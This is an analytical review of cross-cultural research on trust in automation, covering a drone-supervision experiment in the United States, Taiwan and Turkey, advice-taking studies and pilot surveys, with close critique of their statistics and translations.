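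The final round used 120 students from each country. Chien dropped items that overlapped with more than one topic, then a group of three that were not consistent enough with one another, leaving 18. Nine measure general trust before a person uses a particular system. They ask how much a smartphone improves the person's performance, how good its information is, and whether the person would use it under pressure. The other nine measure trust in a specific system after the person has used it, with GPS as the example.

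Two university language instructors translated the scale into Chinese, and colleagues in Istanbul translated it into Turkish. Trust is difficult to translate because the English word covers several ideas, including confidence in someone's ability, belief in their good intentions and willingness to depend on them. Other languages divide these ideas between words differently. The Melbourne team used a common safeguard called back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into English so that researchers can compare it with the original. This catches outright mistakes, but a word can translate back correctly and still have a different range of meaning from the English one.

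None of the 18 English items uses the word "trust". Three of the GPS items use "confident about", "depending on" and "rely on". The Chinese version has one expression for confidence and another for dependence, but the Turkish version uses a single verb for all three, *güvenmek*, which can mean to trust or to rely on. The Turkish items therefore separate the attitude from the behaviour less clearly than the English ones.

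The general items are more plainly mismatched. The English and Chinese versions refer to a smartphone, while the Turkish version refers to a *cep telefonu*, a mobile phone. The Turkish version also changes the item about being satisfied with the phone's information to one about that information being sufficient, which nearly repeats the previous item.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average general trust was 3.69 in the United States, 3.48 in Taiwan and 3.26 in Turkey. This fits the prediction that people in dignity cultures start with the most trust and people in honour cultures with the least.

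| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves performance | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Provides good information | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| Useful under pressure | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |

But about three-quarters of the gap between the United States and Turkey comes from the three items about information. The two countries hardly differ on performance, where Taiwan scores highest. Turkish students may have thought less of the information on their phones, or some may have pictured a more basic phone. If the wording should also have lowered the performance scores, it can't explain the whole gap, though a basic phone could plausibly help someone at work without providing much information.

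The statistical tests partly support the scale. The items formed the same groups in all three countries, but their loadings were not quite equal, mainly because one general item worked less well in Taiwan and one specific item worked less well in the United States. When Chien let the general item's loading vary between countries, the other eight general items passed the test for equal loadings, while the result for the specific items was then borderline significant. Both sets of items passed when Chien compared only two countries, leaving out Taiwan for the general items and the United States for the specific ones.

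Chien concludes from this that researchers can compare total scores between cultures, and in a 2017 data deposit Chien and co-authors call the scale "universal" and robust across national cultures. The published tests do not fully support these claims because they cover the grouping of items, their loadings and the weights of each topic, but not the intercepts, where countries A and B differed. The scale is therefore less suitable for deciding which country trusts automation most than for testing whether, within each country, people who trust a system more also rely on it more.

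## Does lower trust lead to better checking?

People in honour cultures are slow to trust, so Chien and colleagues predicted that they would monitor automation more closely. They tested this by having 360 students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey supervise simulated drones, because people answering a questionnaire have no machine to supervise. The Turkish students trusted the software least, as expected, but they also checked it least and accepted more of its mistakes than the others.

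### The drone task

The researchers recruited 120 students from each of three universities: the University of Pittsburgh, National Chengchi University in Taipei and Özyeğin University in Istanbul. All had gone to school in the country they represented, and none had supervised drones before. After 20 minutes of training, each student controlled five drones in two ten-minute sessions. The drones flew twice as fast in one session, so they reached their targets sooner and the students had to make decisions more often.

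The students had two jobs at once. The first was to steer the drones away from each other and from danger zones. *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reports this part of the experiment separately. The second was to decide, whenever a drone reached its destination, whether a blurry picture showed an assigned target. They then pressed "Hit" to attack or "Safe" to call the attack off. A program called the target finder helped them by colouring the border of the picture.

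| Cue | Meaning | What the target finder did | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Target likely | Drew a box around it | 80% |
| Yellow | Target possible | Drew a box around it | 80% for half the students, 20% for the other half |
| Green | Target unlikely | Drew nothing | 80% |

The reliable version was right 80% of the time and the unreliable one 60%. The extra errors were all false alarms under the yellow cue. A student who disagreed with a green cue had to find the target and draw the box by hand.

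Before deciding, students could press "Check" and wait three seconds for a sharper picture, a significant delay for someone with four other drones in the air. After each decision they learned whether they had been right, which gave them a better chance to calibrate their trust than many real overseers have.

### Who checked

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
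| Share of pictures checked | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Checked under red | 59% | 65% | 56% |
| Checked under yellow | 50% | 52% | 42% |
| Checked under green | 32% | 33% | 27% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |

The initial ratings are the smartphone scores from Chien's trust scale. After each session, the students rated the target finder. The Turkish students again gave the lowest ratings, while the American and Taiwanese ratings were similar to each other. *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) reported only the trust ratings from this experiment. A reader of that paper alone could reasonably have expected the Turkish students to be the most careful overseers.

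In fact, they checked less than both other groups. The gap was widest under the yellow cue, where Chien and colleagues considered checking most necessary. The American and Taiwanese students did not differ significantly in how much they checked overall, even though the Taiwanese students started with less trust. The unexpected result therefore comes from one group of students, and three countries are too few to establish that more trusting populations generally check more.

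In the published paper, Chien and colleagues accept that this refutes their prediction. Chien's dissertation had treated the same checking figures as partial support for it, apparently because the Taiwanese students were among the more vigilant. The paper's interpretation is more convincing. Chien and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers, using a similar button, had taken a lack of checking as a sign of trust. By that measure, the Turkish students would have been the most trusting of the three groups.

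The reason the Turkish students checked so little is less clear. Chien and colleagues suggest that these students had little trust in how automated systems work, which made it difficult for them to judge this one, and recommend extra training in the theory behind it. But the evidence for that lack of trust is the three questionnaire items about the quality of a phone's information, and the Turkish translation may have distorted those items. The researchers also suggest that the students relied less on the warnings and more on their own abilities, which doesn't fit well with the finding that they agreed with the target finder as often as everyone else.

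The dissertation offers another possibility, that students came to trust the target finder because they checked it and found it was right. Low trust would then result from not checking. This could explain the ratings after the sessions, but not the differences in initial trust.

### Catch rates and false override rates

The dissertation divides the students' decisions into over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance, which covers everything else. It also gives the share of recommendations that students followed. These figures are enough to calculate a catch rate and a false override rate for each country.

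For example, American students followed 66% of the target finder's recommendations and rejected 34%. They followed wrong advice (over-reliance) in 12% of all decisions and rejected correct advice in 6%, so they rejected wrong advice in 34% − 6% = 28%. The target finder was therefore wrong in 12% + 28% = 40% of cases, and the Americans caught 28 of every 40 errors.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
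|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Over-reliance | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| False override rate | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The last three rows are approximate because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that the Turkish students differed from the others in sensitivity and hardly at all in response threshold. The Turkish students rejected the machine's advice as often as the others did, but were worse at picking which advice to reject. They caught fewer errors and also rejected more correct answers, whereas an unusual reluctance to contradict the machine should have lowered both their catch rate and their false override rate.

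Less checking could be part of the reason, since someone who skips the sharper picture has less evidence. Less skill at the task could be another part. Comparing the accuracy of checked and unchecked decisions would help separate the two. If Turkish students did as well as the others whenever they checked, the remedy would be to get them to check more.

All three groups of students were much more accurate than the unreliable target finder, but only two were more accurate than the reliable one. The unreliable one was right 60% of the time, and the groups made 80%, 79% and 75% correct decisions with it. The reliable one was right 80% of the time, and the groups scored 84%, 81% and 78%. The Turkish students, who scored 78%, would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

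### After the first failure

Chien and colleagues also looked at what students did on the decision immediately after the target finder's first failure.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 56% | 65% | 62% |
| Over-reliance | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Appropriate reliance | 53% | 55% | 39% |
| Under-reliance | 11% | 11% | 15% |

On this measure, the Turkish students did much worse than the other two groups. But in every country, over-reliance was two to three times as common as it was over the whole session. Chien and colleagues found this surprising, because people usually become more suspicious of a machine that has just failed.

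Much of this may be arithmetic, because people who receive more wrong advice have more chances to follow it. By the same calculation as before, the target finder was wrong in roughly 63% of these decisions for the Americans, 58% for the Taiwanese and 67% for the Turkish students, compared with about 40% over the whole session. It isn't clear why errors were so common at this point, but they probably account for some of the Turkish figure of 45%.

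This is only a partial explanation. The Turkish students caught about a third of the errors they faced at this point, while the Taiwanese caught about 41% and the Americans nearly half. Although the American and Taiwanese students had almost the same rate of over-reliance, the Americans probably caught more errors. These figures are rough because each student contributed at most one decision per session.

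The difference also did not last. Chien's dissertation combines the decisions that followed any failure, and in these over-reliance did not differ significantly between countries (20% in the United States, 16% in Taiwan and 20% in Turkey). The Taiwanese students had the most appropriate reliance, at 76%, against 71% for the American students and 67% for the Turkish students. The Turkish students under-relied more than the others, at 12% against 7%, which suggests that they were too quick to reject the machine's good advice. The first failure alone would give the opposite impression, that they over-trust a faulty machine.

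The results gave little support to the predictions about recovery. Turkish students were predicted to be the slowest to return to the machine, but after the first failure they followed it about as often as the Taiwanese did and somewhat more often than the Americans. The Taiwanese were predicted to be the quickest, and they did follow it most, but the differences between the countries were not significant. Chien and colleagues count these results as partial support for the prediction about Taiwan and reject the one about Turkey. The abstract still describes the cultural differences as "consistent with 10 cultural hypotheses".

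### When the software gets worse or the work gets faster

Students in the three countries also responded differently to an unreliable target finder. In Taiwan, students with the unreliable version checked fewer pictures than those with the reliable version (47% versus 55%). In the other two countries, they checked slightly more.

| Share of pictures checked, reliable → unreliable | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
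|---|---|---|---|
| All cues | 47% → 50% | 55% → 47% | 41% → 43% |
| Red | 62% → 55% | 72% → 57% | 59% → 54% |
| Yellow | 48% → 53% | 55% → 49% | 39% → 44% |
| Green | 30% → 34% | 36% → 30% | 27% → 27% |

Only the yellow cue differed in reliability between the two versions. The American and Turkish students with the unreliable version checked yellow more and red less, which was a sensible use of their time. The Taiwanese students with that version checked every colour less.

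This result bears most directly on whether oversight weakens differently across populations, because it suggests that Taiwanese overseers check less when the machine needs more checking. The evidence is limited, though, because each student used only one version of the target finder and so never saw it deteriorate. The drop in checking also had little visible effect on the quality of decisions. Taiwanese accuracy was only two points lower with the unreliable version, compared with four points in the United States and three in Turkey. A student who had learned that yellow boxes were usually wrong could press "Safe" without looking and be right four times out of five.

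Among students who had the unreliable machine, checking did not differ significantly between the three countries. So the main finding that Turkish students checked less comes mostly from students with the reliable machine, who lost less by not checking.

Workload had no significant overall effect on checking, but it interacted with reliability. The published averages seem to contain an error. In the printed averages, students checked more with the reliable version whether or not they were busy, which contradicts the averages by country. The two sets match almost exactly if the "reliable" and "unreliable" labels are swapped for the busy sessions. With the labels swapped, students with the reliable version checked 52% of pictures when they weren't busy and 44% when they were, while those with the unreliable version checked 45% and 48%. This would fit what Parasuraman and Manzey found about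 complacency.

Busy students also agreed with the target finder's boxes a little more often, which may have helped some of them. In the fast session, accuracy rose by four points in both Taiwan and Turkey but fell by two points in the United States. Chien and colleagues suggest that students who were no more accurate than the software gained by following it more.

### How large the country effects are

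In this experiment, country usually explained between 1% and 5% of the variance, which looks tiny next to some of the effects of reliability.

| Share of variance explained by | Country | Workload | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with correct boxes | 4.6% | 44.1% | 94.9% |
| Rejecting false alarms | 1.7% | 6.2% | 81.9% |
| Correct decisions overall | 6.0% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Checking | 2.3% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |

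The shares in each row can total more than 100% because each one leaves out the variance that the other factors explain. The figures for checking were calculated from the published test statistics.

The very large effects in the first two rows are weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Suppose red and yellow cues are equally common and an overseer never makes a mistake. With the reliable target finder, 80% of the boxes are correct, so this person agrees with a correct box in 80% of cases. With the unreliable one, only half of the boxes are correct, so the figure falls to 50%. A statistical test would show a huge effect of reliability even though the person's judgement had not changed. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that students rejected more false alarms with the unreliable version partly because there were more of them. Some of the large workload effects could have a similar cause if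 the fast and slow sessions contained different mixes of cues.

This problem affects accuracy and checking less, and country influenced both more than workload or reliability did. An effect that explains 6% of the variance can also matter in practice. Here, one group made 82 correct decisions per hundred and another made 76. The share of variance is low because students in the same country differed so much from each other, so an employer would learn far more about an overseer's catch rate by testing that person than by asking where they come from.

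### What could be wrong with the comparison

Each of the 360 students took part in two sessions, for a total of 720. A student who checks a lot in one session probably does so in the other, so the second session adds less information about a country than a new person would. The analysis does not seem to account for this. The tests of checking and accuracy have 672 error degrees of freedom, a figure that reflects the number of independent observations. This is the figure for 720 separate people divided among the experiment's 48 combinations of conditions. A comparison between countries should have had 336.

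The size of the correction depends on how strongly a student's checking rates in the two sessions are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the test statistic for country would fall from 7.9 to 5.2, which is still clearly significant. The statistic for the unusual Taiwanese response to unreliability would fall from 3.4 to 2.3, which is not significant. That result would remain significant only if the correlation were below about 0.13, which seems very low for one person doing the same task twice within an hour. The finding that Turkish students checked less is therefore fairly reliable for these students, but the Taiwanese drop may be due to chance.

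These differences may not be cultural, because the study used only one university per country and the students differed in other ways. Chien, Lewis and colleagues report that the Taiwanese students used a computer for an average of 30.5 hours a week, the Americans for 25.3 and the Turkish students for 17.7, the same order as their checking rates. They also report that the Americans studied information science and the others studied business, but their data archive lists computer science for Taiwan and psychology for Turkey. Either way, the Turkish students came from a less technical field than the Americans. The Turkish group also had more women, 95 out of 120 compared with 80 in each of the other groups.

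Some direct evidence suggests that the students differed in skill. A quarter of them had to keep the drones apart without automated help. In this group, the Turkish students had a collision damage score of 22.1, compared with 16.3 for the Americans and 16.4 for the Taiwanese. Trust in automation can't explain the Turkish students' worse score, because this group steered by hand. The difference was only just significant, even with each session counted separately, but it is in the direction one would expect if the Turkish students found the simulation harder. A student struggling to keep five drones from colliding has less time for three-second checks.

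All the participants were novices with 20 minutes of training, and no real lives were at stake. Trained drone operators might differ less if training gives them similar habits, or they might differ in other ways.

### Trust and checking in the same country

A less trusting group can check less than a more trusting one, even if each person in it checks more when their own trust falls. Comparing people within a country avoids some of the differences between the three universities.

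Chien's dissertation reports correlations between students' trust in the target finder and their behaviour. Students who trusted the software more followed it slightly more in the United States (0.18) and Taiwan (0.19), but there was no significant relation in Turkey (0.06). In Taiwan, more trusting students also over-relied on it slightly less (−0.19). This doesn't necessarily mean that trust made them better overseers, because the calculation combines students who had different versions of the target finder. Those with the reliable version had good reason to trust it more and fewer errors to wrongly accept, which alone could produce a negative correlation.

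*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Participants rated their trust in an AI assistant after each interaction, and the researchers compared each rating with the next decision. Higher trust went with more over-reliance (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations use the average at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individuals, so they can't be compared directly with Chien's. But the study is better evidence that people who come to trust a particular system more also let more of its errors through, because it measured trust before each decision and analysed each task separately.

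In everyday use the connection may be weaker. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. While 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, but it became −0.12 when Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question. These careless respondents may have hidden a weak tendency for trusting people to check less, though the revised correlation is still not significant. The survey also relied on one question for each attitude and on people's own accounts of how much they check. Pyae suggests that many users check out of habit, whatever they think of the chatbot.

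People may also rely on a system they distrust because the alternative is unpleasant. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more, because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. If those barriers are higher in some countries, people there could rely on AI more than people elsewhere without trusting it more.

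### Showing the reason for a recommendation

In the steering half of the drone experiment, students got different kinds of help from a conflict detector, which predicted when a drone was about to hit another drone or enter a danger zone and was right 90% of the time. A quarter of the students got no help. One group saw the danger highlighted on the map and had to plan a way around it. Another group was only offered a new route, which they could accept with one click without seeing the route or the danger. The last group got both the highlight and the offer.

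The groups differed in degree of automation, which is how much of the work the machine does, and in transparency, which is how much information it gives people for predicting what it will do. Chien and colleagues expected trust to matter most when transparency is low, because people who can't see the reason for a recommendation have to rely on trust to decide whether to accept it.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
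|---|---|---|---|
| Routes accepted, offer only | 6.6 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Routes accepted, offer and highlight | 13.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| Collision damage, no help | 16.3 | 16.4 | 22.1 |
| Collision damage, highlight only | 11.9 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| Collision damage, offer only | 14.2 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| Collision damage, offer and highlight | 9.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 |

When students could not see the danger, the Taiwanese accepted far more routes than the others. Adding the highlight doubled acceptance in the United States and tripled it in Turkey. The countries then no longer differed significantly in either acceptance or collision damage. Chien and colleagues tested each display separately, so their results don't prove that the gap between countries shrank, but the Turkish score fell substantially, from 21.4 to 10.4.

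Trust correlated with acceptance when students got only the offer (0.30), but not significantly once they could see the danger (0.09), which supports the researchers' theory. They also report that trust had a strong effect in Turkey (0.44), a moderate one in the United States (0.27) and none in Taiwan (0.17). Each of these figures comes from only 30 students, and the three don't differ significantly, so they are weak evidence that trust works differently in these countries.

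Chien and colleagues describe the Taiwanese students' readiness to accept unexplained routes as automation bias, which they had predicted for a face culture, but this is a harsh description of good decisions. The detector was right nine times out of ten, and its routes always avoided the danger. A student who accepted every route would have had no collisions and only a few needless detours. The American and Turkish students who refused most offers were under-relying on a good system. To demonstrate automation bias, the researchers would have to show that Taiwanese students accepted more needless detours than other students who accepted as many good routes.

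In every country, however, damage from danger zones was more than twice as high with the highlight alone as with no help. The researchers think that the marks for danger zones were hard to see and that students dealt with the more obvious collision warnings first.

Chien and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that it might be unwise to introduce driverless cars without steering wheels in honour cultures. Students at one Istanbul university are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the Turkish students accepted almost as many routes as the others once they could see what the software was trying to avoid.

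## Do people in different countries take a machine's advice differently?

The Taiwanese students in the drone experiment readily accepted routes they could not see. But the routes always avoided the danger, so the experiment did not test whether these students would have accepted bad ones too. Most cross-country experiments on advice have the same limitation. Researchers have found some differences in how people in China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States respond to computers and robots, but they have seldom made the advice wrong on purpose. Their results therefore mostly concern willingness to follow a machine and provide little evidence about over-reliance.

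### How researchers measure the influence of advice

In a typical experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the adviser, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone estimates a region's annual rainfall at 1,000 mm, the adviser says 1,400 mm, and the person settles on 1,100 mm. The weight is the 100 mm shift divided by the 400 mm gap, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway toward it, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

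The formula does not include the true rainfall. If it was 1,500 mm, the person should have moved further, and if it was 900 mm, they should not have moved, but the weight is 0.25 in both cases. The weight is also undefined when the adviser repeats the person's first estimate, so it can't measure cases where a machine confirms someone's mistake.

When a decision has only a few options, researchers count how often people follow the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, counts right and wrong advice separately, which gives both a catch rate (how often people reject wrong advice) and a false override rate (how often they reject right advice). A study in which the advice is always right can measure only the false override rate. For example, it would find no difference between a country where people accept 90% of all advice, right or wrong, and one where they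 accept 90% of right advice but 40% of wrong advice.

Researchers who simulate the machine can choose exactly which answers are wrong, so they could show the same errors to people in every country. About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the machine, but they caution that people may behave differently with a real system.

### German and Chinese students

A fair comparison needs a task that is equally hard in each country, because people take more advice on difficult tasks. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) criticise an earlier comparison of French and Japanese students on these grounds. The Japanese students followed advice more, but some questions were about Western subjects, such as the year Marilyn Monroe died. Their first estimates were also much less accurate than the French students', so they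 may simply have needed more help.

Schultze and Chen designed a task that required no local knowledge. They gave 149 German and 142 Chinese university students several imperfect rainfall measurements for each of 12 unnamed regions. The students wrote down their estimates, then saw those of an adviser who had different measurements of the same quality. The researchers told them that the adviser was a computer simulation of an average participant, so the advice fell somewhere between a machine's and another participant's.

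The students and the adviser had equally good information on average, so the best average weight to give the advice was 0.5. The Chinese students gave it 0.44 and the Germans 0.37, so both groups relied on it too little. The Germans most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese students most often chose the midpoint between it and their own estimate.

These weights would make little difference to accuracy if people applied them consistently. When two estimates have independent errors of equal size, the variance of the combined error is proportional to (1 − w)² + w², where w is the weight given to the advice. A weight of 0.44 makes the typical error less than 1% larger than the minimum, and a weight of 0.37 makes it about 3% larger. Always ignoring the adviser makes it 41% larger. The average weight therefore matters less than whether people vary it sensibly.

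Here the German students did better. Each student and the adviser had either three or six measurements, and the student could see how many each had. The best weight to give the advice is the adviser's share of all the measurements, which is 0.5 when both have the same number and 0.67 when the student has three and the adviser has six.

| Change in weight of advice, in percentage points | Best response | Germany | China |
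|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser has six measurements instead of three | +17 | +9 | +5 |
| Student has six measurements instead of three | −17 | −4 | +2 (not significant) |

Neither group adjusted enough, but the Germans adjusted more. A manager who wanted staff to use good advice might prefer the average weight the Chinese students gave to advice, while one who worried about advice of uneven quality might prefer the Germans' greater adjustment.

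The adviser never gave wrong advice that looked reliable. In a preliminary experiment with 83 German students, Schultze and Chen did include cases in which the adviser had no measurements and guessed at random. The students knew this and still gave the guesses a weight of 0.08. Schultze and Chen left such cases out of the comparison with China. Advice labelled as a guess is also much easier to recognise than a confident error.

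Schultze and Chen think the Chinese students' readiness to compromise fits a collectivist culture. They add that Germany scores higher on uncertainty avoidance, and that ignoring a conflicting opinion is one way to remove the ambiguity it creates. Power distance could also have had an effect, if the Chinese students felt more obliged to work hard for the experimenter. The Chinese students were also five years younger on average. The researchers were able to test whether arithmetic ability explained the difference, and found no sign that either group was better at averaging its measurements.

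The difference of seven percentage points is also small compared with the differences between studies in the same country. The average weight people gave to advice in published experiments ranges from under 20% to almost 80% in Germany, and from 24% to 65% in China. A meta-analysis that Schultze and Chen cite found no significant relation between a country's individualism and this weight. They argue that differences between tasks may have hidden a relation, which is possible but also suggests that the task usually influences people more than their nationality does.

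### Indian and OECD participants

Some studies describe "AI authority" in Asian countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) explains this as a tendency to overestimate what AI can do. If this tendency were common in India, Indians should rate a machine's competence highly and follow its advice more readily than a person's.

Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *From OECD to India*, comparing 302 people in India with 351 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the OECD participants lived in Europe. Everyone operated simulated drones, either to rescue people or to stop a terrorist attack, and had 30 seconds to choose between three options. An AI advised them on half of the decisions and a human expert on the other half.

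Some participants decided for themselves after hearing the advice, while others could intervene after reviewing a decision the expert had already made. The second arrangement is closer to supervising an automated system, but the analysis of reliance combines the two.

| Average rating | India | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of the AI | 5.22 | 5.66 |
| Competence of the human expert | 5.46 | 5.14 |
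| Moral trust in the AI | 4.99 | 4.35 |
| Moral trust in the human expert | 5.64 | 4.98 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 4.49 | 2.60 |
| Participant's own responsibility | 5.85 | 5.95 |

These averages come from the published regressions. The paper's text describes Indian moral trust as lower, but the regression clearly shows it was higher. The Indian participants rated the AI as less competent than the OECD participants did, the opposite of what we would expect if they saw it as an authority. But they held the AI, its programmers and its sellers much more responsible for the outcome. They also felt just as responsible themselves as the OECD participants did, though an employer might worry that overseers who blame the machine would feel less responsible.

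The differences in trust did not carry over to behaviour. Both groups followed the AI about as often as the human expert, so they showed no sign of algorithm aversion or of special deference to machines. In the first defence mission, the Indian participants followed the AI's advice about 54% of the time and the OECD participants about 51%.

It is hard to tell whether the advice influenced these decisions at all. One sensible option was expected to save the most lives, and another had the best chance of helping at least one person. The experts recommended each half the time. A participant who ignored the experts and always chose the option expected to save the most lives would therefore have agreed with them in half of the decisions, and both groups agreed with them about that often.

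The OECD participants followed more advice over time, reaching about 64% in the last mission, while the Indian participants stayed at about 53%. The increase may reflect growing trust in an adviser that had never failed them. But Agrawal and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so they did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The experts never recommended the poor option, so the experiment provides no evidence about over-reliance in either group. The groups also came from different recruitment platforms and differed in many other ways. For example, 81% of the Indian participants had studied mathematics, compared with 36% of the others, and their average age was 35 rather than 25. Indians who were less used to technology might have given the AI more authority.

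Researchers can distinguish influence from coincidence by randomly giving people different advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) did this with 400 South Korean employees choosing pension investments. One AI model favoured riskier products than another given the same information. About 37% of the difference between the models' recommendations appeared in people's final choices. If everyone had ignored the advice, the figure would have been about zero. The same method would work well for comparing countries, although it too measures influence rather than the ability to recognise a mistake.

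People's stated trust in an adviser was also a poor guide to its influence on them in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), an experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules rather than to the best overall outcome. Moral dilemmas seldom have an agreed answer, so the experiment could not show whether these changes were errors.

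### Robots, email drafts and style

The way a machine words its advice can affect whether people follow it. In *When in Rome*, Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010) had Chinese and American participants make decisions with a robot that communicated either explicitly or implicitly, and recorded how much they changed their decisions after hearing its recommendations. Participants were more likely to follow a robot whose style suited their own culture. Chinese participants responded more to implicit communication, relative to explicit, than Americans did.

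The Chinese participants also had more negative attitudes to robots and, as a result, relied on the robot's advice less. In the rainfall experiment, by contrast, Chinese students followed advice more than Germans did, and in recent surveys China is among the countries that trust AI most. Attitudes may have changed since 2010, or people may think of robots very differently from computer programs. These two experiments don't support a general rule that Chinese people defer to machines.

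If style matters this much, a comparison between countries can depend on which version of a machine the researchers use. Americans might look more compliant with a robot that communicates explicitly, and Chinese participants with one that communicates implicitly, even if both robots made identical recommendations. An overseer who followed a robot more closely because its manner was familiar would benefit only if the robot was usually right.

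*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied how human an AI seemed to 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The effects on engagement and trust differed between countries. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects in some countries.

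Office workers often receive a machine's suggestions as a finished draft. For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write emails in their own language to a superior, for instance to refuse a task. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. They could edit the drafts or ignore them. On average, the Japanese participants kept 87% to 90% of a draft, and the Americans kept about 94%.

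Both groups therefore accepted most of what the machine wrote, although the Japanese participants edited it a little more. Sakai and colleagues also cite an experiment with a different writing tool, in which Indians accepted 25% of its suggestions and Americans 19%. Indians thus accepted more than Americans did, and Japanese people slightly less, a difference that a broad contrast between Asia and the West would miss. However, the two experiments used different tools.

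People's style changed most when the draft clashed with their culture's norms. Japanese participants moved furthest with the direct draft and Americans with the apologetic one. This pattern could arise even if people were equally susceptible to both drafts, so it doesn't show that unfamiliar advice sways them more. Someone who keeps 90% of every draft will end up further from their usual style when the draft is further from it. The weight of advice accounts for this by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the advice.

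No draft in these experiments was objectively wrong, so the closest thing to an error was an unsuitable style. A curt email to a Japanese superior, for example, could damage a working relationship. Participants had to confirm that they wanted to send the message to their boss, yet they left most of the wording unchanged. However, they had no real boss to offend, so they may have been less careful than at work.

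### Statistical literacy and high stakes in 20 countries

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* covers more countries but measures only opinion. This 2025 study recruited participants through social media and analysed complete answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read 12 descriptions of algorithms, six for low-stakes choices, such as restaurants or music, and six for high-stakes ones, such as hiring, court decisions or the brakes of a driverless car. They rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust each algorithm and recommend it to others.

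People in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States gave significantly lower ratings than people in Armenia, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, statistical literacy and familiarity with AI. Armenia was the statistical model's reference country, and choosing a different one could have produced a different list. The full range is more informative, with the highest estimate, for Turkey, only 0.4 points above the lowest, for Japan.

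Each extra point of self-rated familiarity with algorithms, data and AI, also on a scale from 0 to 5, was associated with a rating 0.55 points higher, which is more than the gap between Japan and Turkey. Response styles may explain some of this link, but it still suggests that comparisons between countries could easily mistake a difference in experience with AI for a difference in culture.

The participants also answered 14 questions about statistics. The model gives the following differences in trust between someone who answered every question correctly and someone who answered none correctly.

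| | High-stakes algorithm | Low-stakes algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Description explains the method | −0.60 | +0.62 |
| No explanation | −0.58 | +0.25 |

People who knew more about statistics were more willing to let an algorithm choose a restaurant but less willing to let one choose an employee. The explanations made little difference to this reluctance, perhaps because they consisted of technical phrases such as "clustering statistical techniques" and a brief claim that the method worked well.

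Greater caution about important decisions seems desirable in an overseer, but it could come from a greater readiness to object rather than a better ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The participants never saw an algorithm make a mistake and had no advice to accept or reject. To find out whether statistical training improves oversight, researchers would have to give trained and untrained people in several countries the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, then measure how often they catch the wrong ones and how often they override the right ones.

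## Does national culture affect how pilots and drivers supervise automation?

Most participants in the experiments on advice were novices, and their answers had no real consequences. Airline pilots, by contrast, supervise automation for a living, after years of training and under procedures that are similar around the world. Surveys have still found large national differences in pilots' attitudes to automation, but it is far less certain that pilots also differ by nation in how well they monitor it. Studies of drivers have measured behaviour directly, but only in small groups.

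### What pilots say about automation

For a 1997 paper, Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt surveyed 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations about 11 statements on automation. For each statement, the share of pilots who agreed differed by an average of 53 percentage points between the nations with the highest and lowest agreement. The gaps were widest for statements about liking automation and preferring to use it.

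Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues report in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* that pilots from countries with high power distance were more positive about automation and more likely to use it under all circumstances. On a combined measure of preference for automation and reliance on it, pilots from Switzerland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark scored lowest, and those from Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Cyprus scored highest. The researchers also ranked countries by how readily pilots accept an autocratic captain. For the 17 countries in both rankings, the rank correlation is about 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order.

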